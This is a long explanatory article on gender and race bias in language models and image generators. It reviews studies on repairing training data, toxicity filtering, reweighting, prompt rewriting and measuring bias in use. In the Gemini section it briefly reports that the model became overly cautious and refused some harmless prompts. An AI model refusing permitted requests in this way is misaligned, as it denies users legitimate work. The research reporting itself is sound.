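To test whether repaired text makes a model less biased, Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models using only the data repaired for gender. The models had 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Many earlier studies had compared a model fine-tuned on debiased text with the original model, which can't separate the effect of debiasing from that of extra training. So Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of unchanged Small Heap text about women and men. For further comparison, they used a version that other researchers had made gender-neutral, for example by replacing "he" and "she" with "they".

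The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. RedditBias compares how well the model predicts sentences about a disadvantaged group with how well it predicts the same sentences about the majority. Zero means no difference, and a negative score means bias against the disadvantaged group. CrowS-Pairs gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% is ideal. The BBQ score shows how far the model leans toward stereotyped answers when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it, and HONEST measures hurtful completions. For both, the ideal score is zero. HellaSwag tests common sense.

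| Fine-tuning text | RedditBias | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ | HONEST | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.75 | 64.1% | 0.112 | 0.147 | 60.0% |
| Unchanged | −1.16 | 60.3% | 0.016 | 0.124 | 53.6% |
| Gender-neutral | −1.47 | 64.1% | 0.155 | 0.146 | 54.9% |
| Filtered, plain swaps | −1.41 | 63.1% | 0.056 | 0.117 | 54.0% |
| Filtered, cautious swaps | −1.55 | 62.5% | 0.077 | 0.121 | 54.6% |

Fine-tuning on either debiased version of the text improved the original model's scores on all four bias tests, but fine-tuning on the unchanged text improved them more on three of the four. On RedditBias, the unchanged text improved the score by 3.59, compared with 3.34 and 3.20 for the debiased versions, so fine-tuning alone can account for the whole gain.

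The RedditBias score is a t-value, which is a difference divided by its margin of uncertainty. Values between about −2 and 2 are usually compatible with no difference. All four fine-tuned versions fall in that range, so the test can't reliably rank them. The two smaller models scored −1.42 and −1.24 before any fine-tuning, which left little for debiasing to improve.

### Nurses and engineers

Görge and colleagues also designed a simpler test, in which a model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a". It covers ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male jobs, with 100 completions for each. They reported the results as imbalance scores. For easier reading, the figures below for Llama 3.1 8B convert those scores into women's share of the gendered words.

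| Fine-tuning text | Women's share, female jobs | Women's share, male jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
| Unchanged | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Gender-neutral | 55% | 23% | 32 points |
| Filtered, plain swaps | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| Filtered, cautious swaps | 74% | 47% | 27 points |

With cautious swaps, the male stereotype almost disappeared, and an engineer or mechanic was nearly as likely to be a woman as a man. The female stereotype was slightly stronger than in the original model and 14 points stronger than in the model trained on unchanged text.

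This is what one-sided swapping should do. In the invented text about engineers and nurses, it halved the gap between the jobs while raising the number of women in both. Here the gap was 40 points with unchanged text and 27 with cautious swaps. The gap was also smaller in the other two models than with unchanged text. The debiased text therefore weakened the link between gender and occupation, but it also made the models write about women more often everywhere. Replacing words in both directions might have avoided this, though nobody tested that here.

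The completion test shows that repaired data can change a model in a way the standard benchmarks don't detect. But the test is narrow, because it uses a single sentence pattern and jobs that closely match what the swaps were meant to change.

The experiment was a mild intervention. The fine-tuning text had only about 19 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the models' pretraining data. The researchers used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They didn't pretrain any model from scratch on repaired text. Deleting stereotypes from a small fine-tuning collection may also do little, because a model that already knows a stereotype needs counterexamples to unlearn it. Image classifiers behaved similarly when researchers only left misleading examples out of further training.

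### Repairing text before pretraining

Few researchers have tested repairs made to the text before pretraining, because pretraining takes so much computing time. Even BERT, a small model by current standards, takes more than 500 hours to pretrain on a modern graphics processor. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) cut this to about 30 hours with a similar model that learns from only 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13. The text includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. As in Small Heap, words for men are more common than words for women (2.07% of the text versus 1.03%).

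Before relying on the small model, the researchers applied several known debiasing methods to it and to BERT, and measured how bias and language ability changed in each. The changes followed almost the same pattern in both models, with a correlation of 0.98. They measured bias as the average score on two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which test whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences.

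For the main experiment, they added a swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the text 59% longer. They trained a control model on text with the same number of random duplicates added instead. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a longer text did not mean more training. Swapping kept bias from growing as it did in ordinary training, while the duplicates reduced it only a little. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results.

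Across nine small models of this kind, those that were better at language also scored as more biased, with a correlation of 0.83. A method that only makes a model worse at language could therefore appear to debias it. Swapping slowed learning at first, but the duplicates used as a control slowed it equally without the same drop in bias.

Trhlik and colleagues then tried a more thorough rewrite. A language model went through the text in short chunks and randomly changed the gender or race of people in it, making them women, men or non-binary people in similar numbers. It altered 85% of the chunks. This reduced bias more than simple swapping did, and slightly improved language ability. The researchers suggest that the greater variety of the rewritten text helped, and that the rewriting may have tidied up badly worded sentences.

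They tested toxic text in the same way. Classifiers flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful, including some racist and sexual ones that seem out of place in a collection meant to resemble a child's experience. Deleting all the flagged sentences reduced bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt its language ability about as much without reducing bias as much. Asking Llama 3.3 to rewrite the toxic sentences politely had surprisingly little effect on bias, perhaps because the rewrites introduced some of Llama's own biases.

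These experiments are the best evidence here that repairing text can prevent bias from forming, but their scope is limited. The model fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation, and both bias benchmarks measure preferences between sentences, not decisions about people. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such models to find promising methods, which researchers would then have to confirm on larger models.

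### Does the repair survive later training?

A developer who reduces bias in a pretrained model usually can't control what others do with it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether changing a pretrained model's bias changes the bias of classifiers later built from it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, either to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies or to recognize toxic comments among about 130,000 from Wikipedia discussions.

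Researchers removed a gender direction from RoBERTa's vectors before fine-tuning, much as others had done with word vectors. They varied the strength of the edit from none to 50 times the usual strength, and also tried adding bias. These changes made almost no difference to the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she".

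That alone might mean that the edit had hidden the bias without removing it, as with word vectors. But the researchers also skipped pretraining and fine-tuned a network that started with random numbers. For the biographies, the differences between women and men followed nearly the same pattern across occupations as with pretraining, with a correlation of 0.93. This network had been trained on no other text, so the biographies were enough to produce the bias, and even perfect pretraining text would probably not have prevented it.

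Steed and colleagues also had little success repairing the fine-tuning data. They removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she", but the pattern of bias stayed almost the same. They had already deleted the pronouns, so the classifier must have been using other clues.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this with BERT and also found that balancing the biographies didn't help. They then searched BERT's vocabulary for words with vectors close to "he" or "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the bias for every occupation. Deleting these proxies for gender worked better than balancing because it removed clues that the pronoun counts didn't include.

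Deleting words was less effective for the toxicity classifier. Both teams found that removing group terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning comments reduced bias only in a network without pretraining. Baksi and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned to associate "gay" with insults from web text, where people often use it that way.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, got a more hopeful result by inserting a separate debiasing stage. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize hate speech while penalizing it for relying on group terms. The penalty for each term grows with the square of

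φ = prediction with the term − prediction without it

If deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" lowers the predicted chance of hate speech from 60% to 10%, the drop, φ, is 0.5 and the penalty is large. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on other hate-speech data without any penalty and tested it on 25,000 harmless sentences from the *New York Times* that mention a group.

The finished model misclassified about 19% of these sentences as hate speech, compared with 25% when neither stage included a penalty and 16% when the researchers applied the penalty directly in a single stage of fine-tuning. Much of the benefit of the earlier repair therefore survived. That repair had targeted the same mistake in the same kind of task that the researchers later measured, whereas Steed and colleagues had made a general change to the vectors. Jin and colleagues also report that the benefit carried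 over to different datasets and tasks, though less reliably when they tried removing several biases at once.

### When nobody fine-tunes the model

Most people now use a language model through written prompts, which don't change its parameters, so no later training data can override what the model learned earlier. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, like the sentence about the CEO and the receptionist used to test word vectors. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model linked the pronoun to that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

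They measured this twice, once from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations and once with a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The researchers then added examples to the prompt, varying the number of examples, the mix of occupations and whether the examples fit the stereotypes, and the correlation never fell below 0.90. They found similar correlations for age, but weaker ones for nationality and religion.

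The high correlation shows only that the same jobs remained the most stereotyped. The bias can still shrink, as it did in Llama 3 70B, where the average fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used a simple prompt. They also didn't change the models' original bias and measure the effect, so the study can't prove that debiasing the pretraining text would make the answers less biased.

Still, its results fit those of Steed and colleagues. A classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of biased biographies learns its bias from them, while a model that people only prompt relies on its earlier training. The case for repairing pretraining text is therefore stronger for chatbots than for specialized classifiers. But the Llama, Falcon and Mistral models had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This tuning reduced their bias somewhat but largely preserved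 its pattern, and other research on hiring has found that later training can add new biases.

### What toxicity filters throw away

Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias in the small model, but the method depends on identifying those sentences correctly. Hate-speech classifiers often misclassify a mention of a group as an attack on it. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on hate-speech data without debiasing, it misclassified about 31% of the harmless newspaper sentences, although the share varied widely between runs. They also cite evidence that such classifiers wrongly flag text in African American English more often than other text. Using one of these classifiers to clean a training dataset would therefore delete some ordinary writing by and about the people the filter was supposed to protect.

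Filtering with a simple word list can also remove a disproportionate amount of text by or about minority groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models. Its makers had dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. The filter removed about 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in white American English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. These percentages are approximate because a program guessed the dialects, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

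In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2, an early text generator, including further training on text without toxic passages. The model's predictions worsened more for text in African American English and text that mentioned minorities than for other text. Even if a system built on such a model is polite to everyone, it may be less useful to people who write in African American English or about minorities.

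The bias benchmarks in the BabyLM study wouldn't reveal this kind of damage, because they don't test how well the model handles different dialects. Trhlik and colleagues checked 200 of the sentences their classifiers had labeled as toxic and found that the vast majority were, but they didn't measure whose writing they had deleted. Words for Muslims and for Jewish people each made up less than 0.01% of the text, so losing even a few harmless sentences about either group could matter.

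Filtering has another drawback if the model might later have to moderate comments. Görge and colleagues cite research on models with 1.5 billion parameters in which removing toxic text made the models less likely to produce it but worse at identifying it. Rewriting toxic sentences keeps more of the original information, but it reduced bias less in the BabyLM study.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to the newest models. C4 is old, and leading developers rarely publish their training text or exact filters, so outsiders can't repeat the same counts.

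### Models that pass the test

A repaired model may still make stereotyped associations even if it answers direct questions about groups fairly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study associations that people may not admit to or notice. In their version, they give a model two names, such as a typically male and a typically female name, and ask it to pair each word in a list with one of them. A model shows an association if, for instance, it keeps pairing science words with the male name.

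In a second test, the model chooses between two people, such as which should lead a science workshop. Comparing two people tends to bring out more bias than assessing each alone. The researchers tested eight models that developers had trained to behave acceptably, and looked for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found widespread stereotyped associations in models that showed little bias when asked about it directly.

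In a word-pairing task, a model has little to base its answers on except associations, so a strong result doesn't mean the model would treat people unfairly in every real task. The decision test is more relevant to actual use, and its results agree with the hiring experiments in which models looked fair in simple tests but favored some groups once the researchers added realistic details.

Recent work suggests that fair answers to direct questions can depend on a small part of a model. In *I CAN DEBIAS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral and two other models questions that didn't contain enough information to answer. In one question, Daniel and Susan both got hard math problems in a job interview, and the model has to say who is good at math. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Mistral gave the right answer 71% of the time. This fell to 5% when the researchers switched off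 selected internal units with less than 2% of the model's parameters, but only to 63% when they switched off randomly chosen units.

The test counts any answer other than "can't answer" as wrong, so the main change was that Mistral no longer reliably declined to guess. It may not have chosen the stereotyped person every time. But the experiment shows how a model could do well on such questions while still having the associations that lead to a bad guess.

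Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on questions of this kind. After ordinary fine-tuning, scores on open-ended fairness tests fell by 1.4% to 4.5%. Training only the selected units improved fairness on a wider range of tests, including ones for implicit bias.

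## Image generators: filtered training data and corrections made in use

Filtering can skew image datasets as well as text datasets. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images before training DALL-E 2, an image generator launched in 2022. The filter removed more pictures of women than of men, so the company reweighted the remaining images to compensate. Later generators still depict some groups much more often than others, and companies have also tried to correct this after training, for example by editing users' prompts.

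### What the filter took out

OpenAI trained classifiers to recognize the unwanted pictures, starting with a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each kind. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all unwanted pictures, even if that meant many false alarms, because teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break any rules.

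To see the effect of filtering, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, another of its image generators, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data drew more men than women, while the one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that pictures of women in the dataset may be sexualized more often, so even an accurate filter would remove more of them. It also suggested that the classifiers may have been biased, removing harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men.

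Word counts from the captions showed the same pattern. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That change seems too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. Either the filter removed an unusually large share of women in business settings, or the generator amplified a small change in its data.

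### Restoring the original mix

OpenAI illustrates its fix with a hypothetical dataset that has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. A filter removes half of the cat pictures and three-quarters of the dog pictures, leaving twice as many cats as dogs. Counting each mistake on a dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

A real filter affects many kinds of picture that nobody has listed. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture x is

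weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier estimates an 80% chance that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the cats and dogs example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data. A picture of a dog therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, and its weight is 1.5. For a cat, the chance is about 43% and the weight is 0.75, so each dog picture again counts twice as much as each cat picture.

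OpenAI deliberately made this classifier weak, using a single linear layer on top of a small CLIP model. A perfect classifier would have learned the filter's own rule and given every picture that passed the filter the same weight, so the weights would have had no effect. The weak classifier detects only the broad categories of picture that the filter made less common.

After reweighting, "woman" was about 1% less frequent than in the original data, and "man" about 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's sentence lists the words and the figures in different orders, but The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads them this way.) These figures describe the weighted captions. For the generated pictures, OpenAI reports only that the reweighted model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples of bias OpenAI had already found. Reweighting was meant only to restore the original mix, in which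 most CEOs were men, and OpenAI left the biases of the original data for other work.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and used narrower ones for particularly harmful material, partly to reduce the bias against drawing women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The looser filters keep more real pictures of women in the dataset, which reweighting can't do.

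### Why a balanced dataset can still give unbalanced pictures

A developer could also aim for a share of women other than the original one. But the generated images may not match that share, partly because people write prompts differently from training captions.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares the gender ratios for occupations in Stable Diffusion's images with those in LAION, the web dataset it was trained on. At first, the model seemed to amplify the bias in its data considerably, but the training captions often named the person's gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. When the researchers accounted for such differences, most of the amplification disappeared. They conclude on a poster about the work that models match their training data quite well.

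Suppose, for example, that 100 training pictures have the word "engineer" in their captions, and 30 of them show women. Twenty captions say "female engineer". The other 80 don't mention gender, and only 10 of those pictures show women. The prompt "a photo of an engineer" resembles those 80 captions. A model that matched the gender ratio in those pictures would draw women 12.5% of the time, and anyone who compared this with the overall 30% would conclude that the model had amplified the bias.

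Balancing the dataset could fail for the same reason. Adding 40 pictures captioned "female engineer" would bring women to 70 of 140, or half, but they would still appear in only 10 of the 80 pictures with plain captions. The generator might apply some of what it learned about female engineers to engineers in general, but women might still make up less than half of the engineers it produces from a plain prompt. A developer would probably have to balance the pictures with plain captions to change that. This is compatible with the strong but incomplete link that Girrbach and colleagues found between the counts in LAION and the bias of Stable Diffusion.

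### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Newer generators make better pictures, but they don't reliably produce a fairer mix of people. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. They used five prompts per occupation, such as "a headshot of a nurse", none of which mentioned gender. Each version generated 20 pictures per prompt, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 across the four versions. A program labeled the person in each picture as a man or a woman. Its labels matched those of one of the researchers on 48 of 50 pictures.

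The table compares the results with US workforce figures. Men make up about half of the workers on average across these 20 occupations, so a generator that matched the workforce would draw about 50% men.

| Version | Men in the pictures | Shortfall of women, all 20 jobs | Shortfall of women, historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
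| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

The first two versions were about equally biased, the third was worse and the fourth was better. The fourth version's improvement came entirely from historically female jobs. In historically male jobs, the shortfall works out to roughly 13 to 17 points for every version, and the fourth did no better than the first.

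Some individual gaps are very large. Women make up 82% of US social workers but only 22% of those that version 2.1 drew. They make up 48% of scientists in the workforce figures, compared with 1% to 18% in the pictures. These generators therefore exaggerate existing majorities and also show some jobs held mostly by women as held mostly by men. The comparison is rough for some occupations, such as "scientist", which covers both physicists, who are mostly men, and psychologists, who are mostly women.

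Whether the newest version is fairer than the oldest also depends on the target. Gupta and Brown calculated how far each occupation was from an even split and averaged the results. On this measure, version 1.5 scored 28.9 and version 3 Medium 29.1, so there was no improvement. Drawing more women as nurses brings a model closer to the workforce but further from an even split. About 91% of US pilots are men. The earlier versions fell below that share, drawing 80% to 88% men, while the newest exceeded it at 98%.

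Gupta and Brown did not test any version after 3 Medium. The four versions they tested differ in both design and training, so the study can't show why the bias changed.

The wording of a prompt can also affect the gender of the people shown. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, had Midjourney, a commercial generator, draw 67 occupations twice. When the prompt named the job, as in "portrait of a doctor", 82% of the pictures showed men. When it described the job instead, as in "someone who helps people in hospital", 66% did. Each prompt produced only one picture, so the result for any single job means little, but 13 of the 15 jobs for which the gender changed went from a man to a woman. Such a shift would be expected if different wordings draw on different training captions, as the work on LAION suggests.

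### Equal numbers, different poses

Even a generator that drew equal numbers of women and men could depict them differently. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested four generators for this across 20 occupations, using prompts that specify the person's gender, such as a request for a realistic photograph of a woman working as a firefighter. These generators turn random noise into a picture step by step. The researchers made pairs of pictures, one of a woman and one of a man, and started both from the same noise so that only the gender word differed.

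To avoid deciding in advance which differences to look for, the researchers had a vision-language model describe what each person was doing, wearing, holding and looking at, without mentioning gender. A program grouped these descriptions into a fixed list of features, and the model then checked every picture for each feature.

In all four generators, the women were less likely to be doing the job or looking down at their work, and more likely to be idle or posing for the camera. The men more often had the tools, such as the hose, the mop or the judge's gavel. In portraits with no occupation, these differences in activity and head position disappeared, so they come from the combination of gender and job. In three of the four generators, the overall difference in layout was significantly larger for jobs that few women hold. The women also looked younger in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator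 and occupation, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years. This age difference also appeared in the portraits with no occupation.

Counting people can't reveal this kind of bias. Chakraborty and colleagues did not trace the poses to the training data, so their results don't show whether the generators learned them from it.

They did find a way to reduce the difference without retraining. The generators settle most of a picture's layout in the first 10% to 20% of the steps. At each step, the generator predicts how to change the noisy picture, and the prediction depends on the prompt. For a set number of early steps, the new method uses the average

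v = ½ v(man) + ½ v(woman)

where v(man) and v(woman) are the predictions for the two versions of the prompt. After that, the generator follows only the prompt that the user wrote. In one of the generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5, the switch comes after 10 of 28 steps.

The new method removed 58% to 72% of the job-specific differences in layout, and at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender. Adding an instruction to the prompt removed only 14% to 18%. Starting with the prompt for one gender and switching to the other removed more than the added instruction did, but only 76% to 82% of the pictures then showed the requested gender. The new method reduced the age difference by only 29% to 40%, because the generators add such details in later steps.

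The experiment also shows that a good overall fairness score can hide differences within individual jobs. One older method, Fair Diffusion, reduced the overall score for Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 0.42 to 0.02, where 0 means women and men look alike. But the total size of the job-specific differences rose to 129% of the original. The method had reversed some stereotypes, so that men posed where women had posed before, and the reversed differences canceled out the remaining ones in the overall score.

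### Changing the user's words

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people reflect the world's diversity more accurately. The company applied it "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". In internal tests, users were 12 times as likely as before to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

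In the announcement, OpenAI told users that the pictures would change, but not how. A spokesperson later told New Scientist that the company was modifying the prompts. Biderman and colleagues describe this as secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female". They object that this makes the pictures look diverse but leaves the underlying bias intact.

Their objection is right about the model, which still links CEOs with white men when nobody adds the extra words. But users do get more varied pictures, which is a real change in the system's output. The experiments on poses suggest a limit to this change, since adding "female" to a prompt can produce more women firefighters without making them look any more like firefighters. DALL-E 2 wasn't one of the generators in those experiments, but Chakraborty and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it tended to draw women smiling with their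 heads tilted down.

The 2023 DALL-E 3 system card explains how OpenAI tried to make the people in generated images more diverse. ChatGPT turns a vague request into a detailed prompt and passes it to the image generator. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to write more diverse descriptions of people. According to the system card, rewriting can change what a prompt means, carry biases of its own, or go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human.

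The rewriting could also be inconsistent. In one test, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the system tended to make the violinist Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect.

OpenAI tested how well its system rewrote prompts to follow the company's guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned instructions 64.0. Adding a second language model to revise the prompts raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone because a second model would have made the system slower and more complicated.

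### Gemini's historical pictures

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google then stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan added that a request for a specific kind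 of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", should produce exactly that.

Raghavan makes the aim clear but not the method, since "tuning" could mean retraining the model on different examples, changing its instructions or rewriting users' prompts. The episode is therefore poor evidence for or against debiasing a training dataset.

It does show why a correction needs to account for context. Neither "a doctor" nor "a German soldier in 1943" specifies race, but history largely determines the soldier's. A rule that applies whenever a prompt doesn't mention race, as OpenAI described its 2022 technique, would treat both prompts the same way. The opposite mistake is to leave all such prompts uncorrected, so that the doctor's race depends on the model's defaults.

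### What newer generators report

OpenAI later tested for both mistakes. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with the image generator that replaced it in ChatGPT. Most of the tests used prompts that left the person's identity open, such as "a doctor". The prompts for the last row of the table implied an identity without stating it, as in "the founding fathers".

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
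|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Men, in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts for individuals that gave both women and men in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Pictures that showed the people the prompt implied | 92% | 97% |

The newer generator was more varied and also made fewer historical mistakes, so the two goals don't have to conflict. But 54% of its prompts for individuals produced people of only one gender in all 20 tries. So although the average was 79% men, many prompts for a particular kind of worker might never produce a woman, rather than producing one about one time in five.

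DALL-E 3's 86% also seems inconsistent with the early trial, in which most of the people were young women. OpenAI had changed the rewriting instructions between the two, but the prompts were different too. Users chose their own prompts in the trial, while OpenAI selected the prompts for the later test. A figure for a generator's gender balance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts produced it.

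OpenAI writes that these figures don't imply a single correct balance. Users can specify the people they want in an image, and the company expects the model to follow the request even if the result is historically inaccurate. OpenAI also planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would again correct the data as well as the prompts.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, describe how well safeguards block prohibited pictures, such as sexual or violent ones. Neither of these more recent reports includes figures on the gender or race of the people the models draw, so they don't show whether the imbalance measured in 2025 has shrunk.

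## The argument for dealing with bias openly where a system is used

OpenAI corrected bias in DALL-E 2's pictures when people used the system, but didn't tell them how. Some researchers think bias should be corrected at that stage, but openly.

1. Data about people record real inequalities, such as the small share of women among engineers.
2. Developers can't erase these inequalities completely, or can do so only by destroying useful knowledge.
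3. Harm arises when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, and an association that is harmful for one purpose may be useful for another.
4. Whoever builds or runs a system should therefore measure its biases in that use, disclose them and correct them there.

### What Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan claimed

Much of this comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who devised the association tests that Gonen and Goldberg later used on debiased word vectors. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which the journal *Science* published in April 2017, they tested ordinary vectors for biases that psychologists had found in people. For each name w, they calculated

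s(w) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

They then divided the difference between the average scores of two groups of names by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result can't exceed 2, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. It was 1.41 for European American names compared with African American names. It was 1.81 for men's names compared with women's, using words about careers and family instead of pleasant and unpleasant words.

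The vectors also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, how strongly the vectors linked an occupation to female words correlated at 0.90 with the share of US workers in that occupation who were women. A historian can therefore use these links as facts about the workforce, even though they would be stereotypes if an employer used them to judge applicants.

The three researchers had drawn stronger conclusions in a longer draft from August 2016, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), when Caliskan was publishing as Caliskan-Islam. They used "bias" for any prior information and "prejudice" for the harmful kind, and gave three reasons why correcting word vectors is difficult. Language contains every kind of human bias, so nobody can list them all. People disagree about what counts as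 prejudice, and their views change. Finally, knowledge of inequality is sometimes useful. For example, gender stereotypes would be bad in a program that assesses job applicants, but a program needs them to work out from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

Under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness", the researchers were skeptical of debiasing word vectors. They were mainly referring to awareness in the machine. People can know a stereotype and still follow a rule against acting on it, and the researchers wanted AI systems to have something similar, such as explicit rules that override learned associations. They thought that open development of AI would do "little" about biases absorbed from language, although they noted that people who can inspect a program can monitor and correct its errors. They also granted that debiasing "has its place" and advised developers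 to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible.

The 2017 article by Caliskan and colleagues is milder. They describe their work as complementary to the 2016 method for editing word vectors. They warn that résumé-screening programs might absorb stereotypes, and recommend "explicit characterization of acceptable behavior", for example through mathematical rules against discrimination in decisions. So they support correcting bias in particular uses, but the call to disclose it comes mostly from other researchers.

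Bryson (2016) came closer to that call in a blog post a month before the draft. She asked who should choose the new norms if technology companies edit the associations in language, and whether the law would regulate them. She preferred to give people measurements of bias so that they could change their culture deliberately. Her objection to secret edits is serious, but leaving the data alone is also a choice, because a popular program then spreads the old norms.

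The 2016 edit of word vectors and adversarial training on photographs both reduced bias with little loss of performance, so the claim that erasure fails or does damage is only partly right. These results count against Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' prediction that fighting prejudice in the vectors would "necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy". Complete erasure is still not possible in most cases, but that is no reason to reject a partial repair that does little harm.

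### A hiring tool that underrates women

Hiring is a good test of the argument because it involves a clear decision. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) mentions an automated hiring system that Amazon stopped developing because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an employer that can interview 80 people, and 50 in each group are qualified. A tool trained on past hiring decisions scores each woman 10 points lower than an equally promising man.

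| Score | Men | Qualified men | Women | Qualified women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 40 | 34 | 20 | 19 |
| 70 to 74 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 65 to 69 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Below 65 | 40 | 6 | 60 | 16 |

With a cutoff of 70 for everyone, the employer interviews 50 men and 30 women. It misses 10 of the 50 qualified men, or 20%, and 23 of the 50 qualified women, or 46%.

The employer could delete the "sex" column and retrain the tool, but career breaks and part-time work could still act as proxies for sex. If deleting the column reduced the penalty from 10 points to 6, the employer would interview about 46 men and 34 women. Most of the gap would remain, and an employer that stopped recording sex altogether could no longer measure it.

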